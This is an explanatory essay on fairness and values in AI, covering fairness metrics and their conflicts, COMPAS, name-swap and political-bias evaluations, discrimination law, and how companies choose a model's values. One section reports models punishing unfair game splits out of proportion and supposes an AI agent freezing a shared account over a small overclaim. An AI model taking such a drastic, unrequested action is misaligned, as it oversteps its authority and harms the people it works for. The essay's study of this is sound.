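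The political philosopher John Rawls was concerned with *fair shares* across a whole society. He imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing what position they themselves would occupy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought their most rational choice would be two principles. *Justice As Fairness* (Rawls, 1985) sets them out. The first gives everyone an equal right to a full set of basic liberties. The second requires that social and economic inequalities attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and that they be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls meant these principles for a society's main institutions, so a company can apply them to a product only by analogy. They suit questions about the combined effect of many decisions, such as whether automated scoring leaves the city's poorest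 households worse off, or who can afford a product.

*Even-handedness between opinions* matters when a tenant asks the chatbot whether rent control works, or wants help writing a letter opposing a new housing block. The chatbot is fair if it would help someone with the opposing view equally well. This kind of fairness does not involve dividing anything up between people.

### Measures for a system that flags people

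Most of the mathematical work on fairness concerns systems that sort people into two classes. Suppose the housing office has a program that flags applicants who are likely to fall behind with the rent, and asks flagged households to find a guarantor. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines the measures that researchers use most. Applied to this example, they are:

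- *Positive predictive value (PPV)*: of the households the program flags, the share that really do fall behind.
- *False positive rate (FPR)*: of the households that would keep up with the rent, the share the program flags anyway.
- *False negative rate (FNR)*: of the households that do fall behind, the share the program fails to flag.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. Both count the same mistakes, but they divide by different totals. If the program flags 500 households and 100 of them would have paid, 20% of its flags are wrong. If 2,000 households in all would have paid, its false positive rate is 5%. The share of wrong flags matters to an official deciding whether to believe a flag. A household that always pays on time has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is its chance of being asked for a guarantor.

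A program has *predictive parity* between two groups if its positive predictive value is the same for both, and *error rate balance* if its false positive and false negative rates are the same for both. Both seem reasonable, and both can be defended as treating like cases alike, because predictive parity makes a flag mean the same for everyone who has it, and error rate balance gives people who behave the same way the same chance of a mistake.

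### Why the measures conflict

A short derivation shows why a program usually can't have both. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that falls behind. In a group of *N* households, *pN* fall behind, and the program correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* households that would have paid gives the false positive rate. *N* cancels, which leaves Chouldechova's formula:

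FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the first factor can differ between them, and it depends only on the base rate. For example, suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 households, and half of group A and a fifth of group B fall behind. The program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall behind | 500 | 200 |
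| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Would have paid | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A household that pays its rent is four times as likely to need a guarantor if it belongs to group A, and this can happen without anyone putting prejudice into the program.

The office can equalise the false positive rates, but this changes something else. It could clear three out of every four flagged households in group A at random. That would lower the group's rate to 5% and leave the PPV at 0.8, but the program would miss 80% of the group A households that fall behind. It could flag another 120 reliable households in group B, which would raise the rate there to 20% and make half the flags in that group wrong. Or it could collect better information about group A and cut the wrong flags there from 100 to 25. This is the best of the three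 options, since it spares 75 households a needless demand and harms nobody. But it also breaks predictive parity, because 94% of flags would then be right in group A and 80% in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They wanted the scores to be *calibrated* within each group, so that about 30% of the people who score 0.3 in either group have the outcome. They also wanted the average score to be the same in both groups among people with the outcome, and the same in both groups among people without it. They showed that a scoring method can meet all these conditions only when the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even coming close requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The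 proof applies whether the scores come from a program or a panel of human officials.

Chouldechova's formula also allows an exception when a flag is never wrong. The false positive rate is then zero in every group, even if the program misses some people. Calibration rules out this exception, because the missed people would still make a low score mean different things in different groups. For a developer this is a technicality, since programs that predict human behaviour both flag some people wrongly and miss others.

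The conflict became public in 2016 through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its questionnaire covers matters such as previous arrests, employment and housing, but not race. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups.

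Both sets of figures were correct. Chouldechova examined 6,150 of the defendants, from Broward County in Florida, and found recorded reoffending rates of 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With base rates that far apart, equal predictive value guarantees unequal error rates. ProPublica counted scores above 4 out of 10 as "high risk", a cutoff some critics thought too low, and the imbalance was still substantial with a cutoff of 7. The data don't show how many people committed another crime, because they record only those the police caught. If officers arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is due to policing.

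### Which measures matter morally

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that most of the measures are not requirements of fairness, so an imperfect system is not necessarily unfair to anybody. In his example, each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. A program predicts heads if the labelled chance is above one half. It ignores the rooms, and no other program could be expected to predict better.

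In room A, twelve people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in exactly the proportions on their labels, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Suppose a program predicts heads for the 0.75 and 0.6 coins and tails for the rest. Its false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, its false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B, and its predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. The rates differ because room B's coins are harder to predict. Hedden finds nothing unfair in this, and concludes that unequal rates don't by themselves make a program unfair.

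Calibration within groups is the only measure that his example doesn't rule out. He thinks fairness may well require it, because if a score of 0.6 meant different chances for different groups, anyone using the scores would have reason to treat people with the same score differently. But he doesn't think it is enough. A lender who gave every applicant the average score for their neighbourhood could be well calibrated while ignoring all evidence that a particular applicant is reliable.

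Philosophers have criticised the argument from both sides. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that even calibration is required, because in ordinary hiring we don't assume that a lack of it amounts to unfair bias. Lily Hu, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, will be miscalibrated for some other group they belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. On the other side, a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts the coin case but denies that it carries over to most automated decision systems in use, where some of the other measures may be necessary. Hedden concedes that rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect how a coin lands, whereas race and sex affect the lives of the people whose data a program uses. He also allows that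 unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, develops the idea of error rates as evidence. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about someone with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what we do to people. She recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups. In the housing example that ratio is 20:20 in group A and 5:20 in group B, so the program errs much further towards suspicion with group A. She thinks a difference like this is a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the program is compounding an earlier injustice, though it doesn't prove unfairness. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King use the same ratio as a sign of whether the people in charge care equally about both groups.

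Hedden and Hellman disagree less about practice than their conclusions suggest. Anyone who publishes a score as a probability should check its calibration in each group, because otherwise the number is misleading. If error rates then differ between groups, somebody has to find out why. If group A's rent records are full of mistakes, the developer can correct them. If its members do miss more payments because their wages are lower, the data are accurate, and the office has to decide whether it can defend demanding guarantors from poorer people. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. An office that could have collected better information about group A but didn't would fail this test.

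The choice of measure also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores are used to decide who gets help. If flagged households received free debt advice instead of a demand for a guarantor, a wrong flag would do them very little harm, and the false negative rate would deserve the most attention. Who should choose between the measures is a separate question about whose understanding of fairness counts.

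### Name-swap tests and how large they need to be

These measures work only if someone can eventually check whether the prediction was right. A general-purpose chatbot mostly does work that has no outcome to check against, like editing a cover letter or suggesting a career. Developers can still test whether it treats people alike by sending the same request twice, changing only a name or group marker, and comparing the answers.

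OpenAI researchers did this on a large scale in 2024, in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, by varying the user's name and having a language model look for stereotypes in the replies. Fewer than 1% of the differences they found between names reflected a harmful stereotype. When asked for simple "ECE" projects, one older model suggested early childhood education projects for a woman's name and electrical and computer engineering projects for a man's. Either reply would seem good on its own, so a grader who reads one answer at a time can't find this kind of bias.

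Hiring is a harder case because the model chooses between people. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested how several leading models screen job applications. In simple set-ups, an instruction not to discriminate removed most bias. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture and a demand to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. Those models now have successors, so the size of the gap is out of date, but developers should still test with the instructions that real customers write and look for bias in both directions, including the one they don't expect.

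Small biases take very large tests to detect. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants with one set of names and 6% with another. Among a million qualified applicants in each group, that is 10,000 more people turned away. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists (5% significance) and at least an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). The number of answers needed for each group is then roughly

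n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94] / (0.06 − 0.05)²

which is about 8,150. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to those two chances. The bracket measures how much the results vary by luck, and the denominator is the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the test. Telling 5% from 10% would take only about 430 answers per group.

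The answers have to be independent. Sending one application 8,150 times would show how the model treats that application and very little about any other. Paired prompts can reduce the number needed, because each application appears under both names, so its quality doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose the verdict changes with the name in 2% of pairs, against one group in 1.5% and against the other in 0.5%. The gap is still one percentage point, but about 1,570 pairs are enough to detect it. Pairing doesn't help if the two verdicts in a pair are no more alike than verdicts on two unrelated applications.

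### When treating groups alike is the mistake

A model could pass every name-swap test and still be unfair, because some differences between people ought to change the answer. A 50-year-old woman who asks which cancer screenings to have should get different advice from a 50-year-old man. The test has to separate what the user has said from what the model infers. Someone called Joan who hasn't mentioned her sex should get the same reply as someone called John, perhaps one that covers both sexes or asks which applies. Once she says she is a woman, giving her the advice meant for men would be a medical error.

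Predictive programs raise the same problem. Hellman mentions that unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. A program blind to race has to give housing the same weight for everyone, so it misjudges people in both groups. It might make fewer mistakes about both groups if it could use race to decide which other facts to rely on. Hedden gives a simpler example, in which the coins carry no labels but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. A program that ignores the rooms can't be calibrated for both. If calibration and blindness do conflict, Hedden would give up blindness.

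That is easier to accept when the groups are rooms than when they are races. People object to being judged by how others who look like them have behaved, even when the statistics are sound, and group membership can become an excuse for not looking at the individual. Often the stronger reply is to collect the missing information about that individual. An office that knows a household's rent history has much less reason to consider the household's ethnicity. Hedden likewise sees the conflict as a reason to look for more information where any exists.

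### Testing for even-handedness between opinions

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a test for political topics in which a model grades the replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) extends the name-swap idea to opinions. Its prompts come in pairs that take opposite sides of a disputed topic, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' health policy and a request to argue for the Republicans'. The grader checks whether both replies have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

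Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and the companies' set-ups differed, so the ranking matters less than the method. A model could be perfectly even-handed by refusing every request, so Anthropic counted refusals separately. They ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Anthropic also counted how often replies acknowledged the opposing view. A persuasive essay that doesn't do this can still be even-handed if the model writes an equally good one for the other side. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view in 46% of replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, although their even-handedness scores were nearly the same.

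OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A grader scored each reply from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Replies to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced more, and charged liberal ones had the strongest effect. This resembles the sycophancy that kindness tests measure, since the model shifts towards the user's view. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

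OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political replies were biased. It would be more useful to publish the share of political replies that show bias.

Both tests depend on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of replies was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The models' agreement doesn't show that they are right, since both may have learned the same blind spot. When they disagreed, it was sometimes because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias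 in Claude*. The main test also covers single replies, mostly on American politics.

A harder problem is that some disagreements don't deserve equal treatment. The evidence that a well-tested vaccine causes autism is not as strong as the evidence that it doesn't, so a grader that rewarded equally strong essays on both sides would reward made-up evidence. Both companies try to allow for this. Anthropic asks for several perspectives where people lack empirical or moral consensus, and for accuracy everywhere. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Someone still has to decide which questions are open, and a company can heavily bias a model through those decisions while its test scores stay excellent.

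### Models that punish unfairness

A model that acts on someone's behalf may also have to respond when other people are unfair. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people do this, using a game from experimental economics. One player divides 30 points with another, either equally or keeping up to 20. An observer with 10 points can then spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. In the study, 1,017 people played 60 rounds each, and four models played the same rounds under personas copied from those people.

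People punished more as the split grew more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models behaved almost as if they were following a rule. They rarely punished an equal split, but the rate jumped at a 16 to 14 split and stayed high. They were also less sensitive than people to the cost of punishing. The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came closer to human behaviour than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it cost more. Asking the players to report their feelings increased punishment, especially for three of the models. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of something that works like emotion, though the question may have just drawn the models' attention to the unfairness.

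Giving up points in a game doesn't harm a model, so it is not very surprising that the models were only weakly sensitive to how many points they had to give up. The lack of proportion is more worrying. Punishing a 16 to 14 split leaves the players with 0 and 14, which is far more unequal than the original split. An AI agent that manages a shared budget might similarly overreact to a colleague who claimed slightly too much, for example by freezing the account. These models are old, but the test is easy to repeat. A developer can vary the size of the offence and how much the model must give up to respond, and check that the response varies with both.

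### What the law settles

Discrimination law limits which of these choices a company may make. American employment law forbids *disparate treatment*, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It also forbids *disparate impact*, which is using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, unless the employer can show that the job requires it. Since 1991 it has also barred employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes in employment tests, which rules out the most direct way of equalising error rates in hiring.

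Writing about constitutional law in 2020, Hellman argued that the law permits more use of race in algorithms than computer scientists assume, because using race inside a program to decide which other facts are predictive doesn't always count as disparate treatment. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions has made any such design riskier, and a developer shouldn't rely on her argument without legal advice.

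Many developers use the "four-fifths rule", under which a selection process looks suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some harmless practices while missing some harmful ones. For example, a small firm that hires five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6 and fails, though chance could easily explain the gap. A large firm that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.82 and passes, though chance almost certainly can't explain the gap. The rule also compares only selection rates, so it doesn't measure whether the right people were selected.

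Federal enforcement in the United States weakened in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order didn't repeal the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit of selection rates by sex and race, but doesn't set a minimum figure that a tool must reach.

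European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, and allows a company to justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess whether people are creditworthy. Developers of these systems must examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and may, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct those biases. The duties for these uses don't apply until December 2027. The Act doesn't specify whether predictive values or error rates should be equal, or how large a gap is acceptable.

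## Whose understanding of kindness and fairness should count

The law leaves companies to define much of fairness and nearly all of kindness, and people's agreement on the words gives them little guidance. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what the principles meant, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Someone who thinks fairness is only about procedures will be satisfied with an unbiased system, while someone who thinks it is also about outcomes will ask who gains and who loses from the technology. Even the agreement on words was narrower than it looked, because companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were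 underrepresented.

In the same way, people who all want a chatbot to be kind may disagree about what it should do. Suppose a hospital writes to a woman that her cancer can't be cured. She doesn't read the language, so her son asks a chatbot to translate the letter but leave out that the cancer is incurable. Some families would see this as an act of love, and others as a betrayal.

### Whether developers must first settle if morality is objective

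Metaethics studies what moral claims mean and whether any are true independently of what people think. It might seem that a developer has to start there. If some moral claims are true in this way, the developer could try to find them and build them in, but if none are, one company's values may seem as good as another's.

In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith give a conditional answer rather than taking a side. If there is a true ethics that binds all rational agents whatever their psychology or culture, they hope Claude will eventually be good by that standard. If there isn't, but humanity's moral traditions would reach a consensus by growing in ways their followers endorse, they want Claude to be good by that consensus. If there is neither, they want Claude to be good by the document's own ideals of honesty, harmlessness and care for everyone affected, as people committed to those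 ideals would refine them on reflection.

These conditions could lead to different results. Suppose that killing animals for food is gravely wrong, whatever people think. Claude should then eventually treat it as wrong, even if every human tradition still permitted it. If there is no such truth, Claude should follow the traditions' judgment. But developers can't test which condition holds, so the constitution also needs a standard that works now. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to act in a way that many people from different ethical traditions would recognise as sensible, open-minded and culturally savvy. They use words like "good" in their ordinary sense and don't want Claude to delay decisions until those words have been defined. They admit that this approach isn't fully neutral between philosophical positions.

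In *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, an article for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Sibarium (2026) criticised the people behind Claude's constitution. The constitution tells Claude to handle some uncertain cases by imagining how a senior Anthropic employee who cares about doing right would respond, but Sibarium points out that several senior employees don't believe in objective morality. Joe Carlsmith, who has written essays arguing against objective morality, conceded in 2020 that an AI system that sacrificed human lives to make paperclips would not be doing wrong "in the eyes of the universe".

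Someone can believe this and still be horrified by the paperclips. People keep promises and look after sick parents without a theory of why this is right, and philosophers who reject objective morality still do both. Askell and Carlsmith rely on the same point when they say neither people nor Claude need to resolve metaethics before trying to be good. The constitution's first condition also gives priority to a true ethics if there is one, whether or not the people who wrote it expect to find it.

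Rejecting objective morality doesn't settle what a developer should build either. Sibarium reports that Nina Panickssery, a safety researcher at Anthropic, doesn't believe in objective values and wants companies to help people do "whatever they'd want". But that companies should defer to users is itself a moral claim. If there are no objective values, a company has no objective duty to defer to users, and it still has to decide whether to help the son or protect his mother.

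Sibarium is more convincing about how much depends on Anthropic's staff. If a model settles hard cases by imagining what a senior employee would think, that employee's views on lying to the dying matter a great deal. But we can't infer those views from the employee's metaethics. Two people who both believe in objective morality can give opposite answers about the letter, and each will think the other is mistaken.

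In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that AI will increasingly create situations in which our intuitions are less trustworthy, so he thinks Claude's ethical theorising matters more than the constitution implies. For example, we have no inherited sense of what is fair when one person and a company's ten thousand AI agents all try to buy the same concert tickets. Theory could help with such cases, but the theories disagree too. Gabriel observes that each of the main Western theories either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known situations or leaves much undetermined.

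Gabriel also explains why finding the right theory wouldn't be enough. Following Rawls, he argues that reasonable people would still disagree, because whoever had found the truth couldn't reliably convince the others by evidence and argument. A company that built the theory into a powerful technology anyway would be imposing it on them, which could become a form of domination. He therefore calls alignment a political problem rather than a metaphysical one, and argues that developers should look for a fair way to choose principles for people who will continue to disagree.

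### The company's own judgment

At present, AI companies mostly decide this for themselves. Joe Carlsmith, speaking in a personal capacity at Yale Law School in March 2026, described Anthropic's process for deciding on Claude's character as "pretty informal", with discussions, an organisation chart and people who make the final decision, as at any private company. He thought the process might need to be more formal as the decisions become more consequential.

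A small group can read the whole specification and notice where one part contradicts another, which is harder when different teams each control a piece of the model's behaviour. It can also correct a mistake quickly, and outsiders know whom to blame.

In *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, told Valentine (2026) that developers should at the very least teach models to be good in the way we teach people to be good. But children learn from parents, teachers and friends who disagree with one another, and a model taught by one company lacks that range of views. A blind spot in a widely used model also affects everyone who talks to it, whereas one family's blind spots mostly affect that family.

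In a speech at the Vatican in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah described the pressures on every leading AI company, including his own (*Address by Christopher Olah*, 2026). He listed the need to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. He said these incentives would always influence the people involved, however sincerely they meant to do right. For instance, a company deciding how much emotional reliance on a chatbot is healthy also earns money from that reliance.

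### Advice from experts and religious thinkers

A company can consult people who have thought about good character for longer than it has. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says it doesn't want to align Claude with any single tradition, and hopes to learn how good character forms and holds up under pressure.

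Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that about 15 religious thinkers met the company in late March 2026 to help refine the constitution, and that a late April meeting included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, said everyone at the session he attended wanted to listen, but there was also a question of what to do with the information afterwards.

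At least one experiment came out of the discussions. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had talked about the mentor who acts as an outside conscience when someone is under pressure to betray their values. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic gave no figures and hasn't yet separated the effect of the reminder from that of pausing. The experiment also concerned how to make a model keep to its values, so it doesn't help anyone choose those values or decide what the chatbot should do about the hospital letter.

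Advisers can describe considerations the company may have missed. A hospital chaplain may have watched hundreds of families decide how much to tell a dying relative, and could warn a developer that the patient often already knows. But advisers represent other people only loosely. Green came to the meetings through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for suggestions, and no congregation elected him. Believers within one tradition also disagree, so the advice may depend on which rabbi or priest the company invites.

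Some critics would call these meetings "ethics washing", meaning that a company borrows the moral seriousness of religion to improve its reputation. Green thinks Anthropic is sincere, and says religious thinkers would soon notice if it weren't. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts it is worth trying to work out whether executives mean what they say. She would rather judge their actions and the incentives their business model creates. Her approach is more useful to outsiders, who can't observe sincerity but could compare the advice with later versions of the constitution if Anthropic published both. She also worries that religious language around AI encourages tribal loyalty and makes it easier for leaders to inspire obedience.

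### Asking the public

Anthropic tried a broader method in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers identified two opinion groups from the votes, kept the statements with broad support in both, merged duplicates, and rewrote the resulting statements as principles for training.

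About half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with the constitution Anthropic was then using. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality, and making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one small model on each document. The models did about equally well in mathematics and language understanding, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine characteristics, such as age, religion and disability.

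The experiment showed that a company can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. But the procedure favoured statements that most people already accepted. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether a model should put the common good before individual liberty, and a divided vote keeps such a question out of the final document. The hospital letter would probably be left out for the same reason. The researchers also had to combine and reword people's statements, which gave them considerable influence over the result.

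OpenAI asked about specific cases instead. In 2025 it had more than 1,000 people in various countries rank several possible replies to sensitive requests and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with those its Model Spec implied. The two sets of rankings largely agreed, and OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec and adopted some of them. Cases reveal disagreements that abstract statements hide, so this method is better suited to finding out what people mean by kindness. However, OpenAI chose the cases and decided which disagreements justified a change.

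Voting can also fail to produce an answer. Suppose three equally large groups are considering whether the chatbot should translate the whole hospital letter, leave out the prognosis, or suggest that the son first ask his mother how much she wants to know.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Translate | Leave out | Ask her |
| Group 2 | Leave out | Ask her | Translate |
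| Group 3 | Ask her | Translate | Leave out |

Two thirds prefer translating everything to leaving the prognosis out, two thirds prefer leaving it out to asking her, and two thirds prefer asking her to translating everything. Whichever option a developer picks, a majority would prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and Gabriel notes that later results, beginning with Kenneth Arrow's, show that every rule for combining individual rankings violates some mild, reasonable condition. A developer can still use votes, but the voting method may determine the result.

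Even a clear majority does not guarantee a good answer. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices that we now condemn, and we may be making similar mistakes.

### How the choice of raters changes a model

Companies also consult people less visibly by paying them to rate the replies used in training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how much it matters who the raters are and how developers handle disagreements among them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five replies to requests about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias on a five-point scale. The replies came from a model without safety training so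 that some would be objectionable.

On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. Some differences followed social groups. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on an ordered scale, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating rather than differences in average scores. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, so a developer who hired only a few women would not get a reliable picture of women's views.

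Ali and colleagues then trained seven small and medium-sized models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, or about 3.5 percentage points, than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

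The experiment shows that a model picks up differences between its raters, but not that liberals or white people teach models to be kinder. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results using some standard of emotional awareness. If conservatives see emotional awareness in replies where this grader doesn't, a model trained on their ratings will lose points even if it has learned exactly what they meant. The grader agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' judgments also depend on whose standard they applied.

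How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. They trained models on the toxicity ratings in five ways and compared each with the untrained model.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each reply | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

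Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. To see why, suppose seven of ten raters find a joke harmless and three find it degrading. Majority voting gives the joke the same label as one nobody minds, so the model never learns that it offends some people.

Part of the gap may come from the amount of data. If raters disagreed about 85% of the replies, requiring agreement would leave roughly 260 of the 1,761 for training. It is fairer to compare averaging with using one rater, since each should give one label per reply. Averaging did much better (0.229 against 0.146), which suggests that the other raters' opinions contain useful information.

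Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Changing the training algorithm made a difference of 0.139 when the researchers trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together. In this study, choices that developers may regard as purely technical changed the model's behaviour more than the choice of raters did. A company that recruits a balanced panel and then takes a majority vote may discard many of the differing views it recruited the panel to capture.

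The study covered two rich countries and underrepresented conservatives and older people. Raters in any country can also choose only between the replies they are shown. Ali and colleagues cite research on 21 leading models whose preferences varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. If no model writes the reply that a Kenyan grandmother would consider kind, her ratings won't reveal it.

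### Letting each user choose

Some disagreements disappear if people can have different chatbots. For example, one user may want blunt criticism of her novel, while another may want encouragement first. Carlsmith favours making models highly adjustable, within limits such as a ban on help with biological weapons. He also sees value in companies offering different characters for people to choose from, but notes that only three or four companies were at the frontier when he spoke, which limits the choice.

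User choice works best for matters that affect only the user. In the case of the letter, the son is the user, but his settings would decide what his mother learns about her own illness. Many questions of fairness also affect people other than the user. The housing office in the earlier example can't let each applicant choose the scoring rule, because a rule that favours one household moves another down the list.

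Even when a setting affects only the user, the company chooses the default, and many people never change it. Users may also choose things they later regret, as with the flattering chatbots that people preferred in the trials on kindness. A developer can make choices easy to reverse and ask users again after a few weeks.

### Principles that people could accept despite disagreeing

Gabriel looks for principles that people with different values could each accept for their own reasons. His leading example is human rights, which one person supports because human life is sacred and another because they reduce suffering. Thinkers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all defended them. Human rights have limits as a guide for AI because they mainly govern how states treat individuals. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave most of a chatbot's decisions open, while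 rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

He doesn't think developers can simply adopt the principles of whatever society a system operates in. Some societies support oppressive practices, groups with different moral views conflict, and a global technology may be hard to divide along national borders.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) apply this thinking to two common targets for alignment: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both are incomplete when a system deals with several parties. In the letter example, the second target doesn't settle whose interests the chatbot should put first, because leaving out the prognosis helps the son, translating it is honest towards his mother, and either choice may harm her.

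Gabriel and Keeling also think these targets have the wrong kind of justification, because neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects, who may hold different values. They propose that developers align systems with principles produced by a fair process. On this view, the mother is owed a justification even though she has never used the chatbot, and "your son asked for it" may not be enough.

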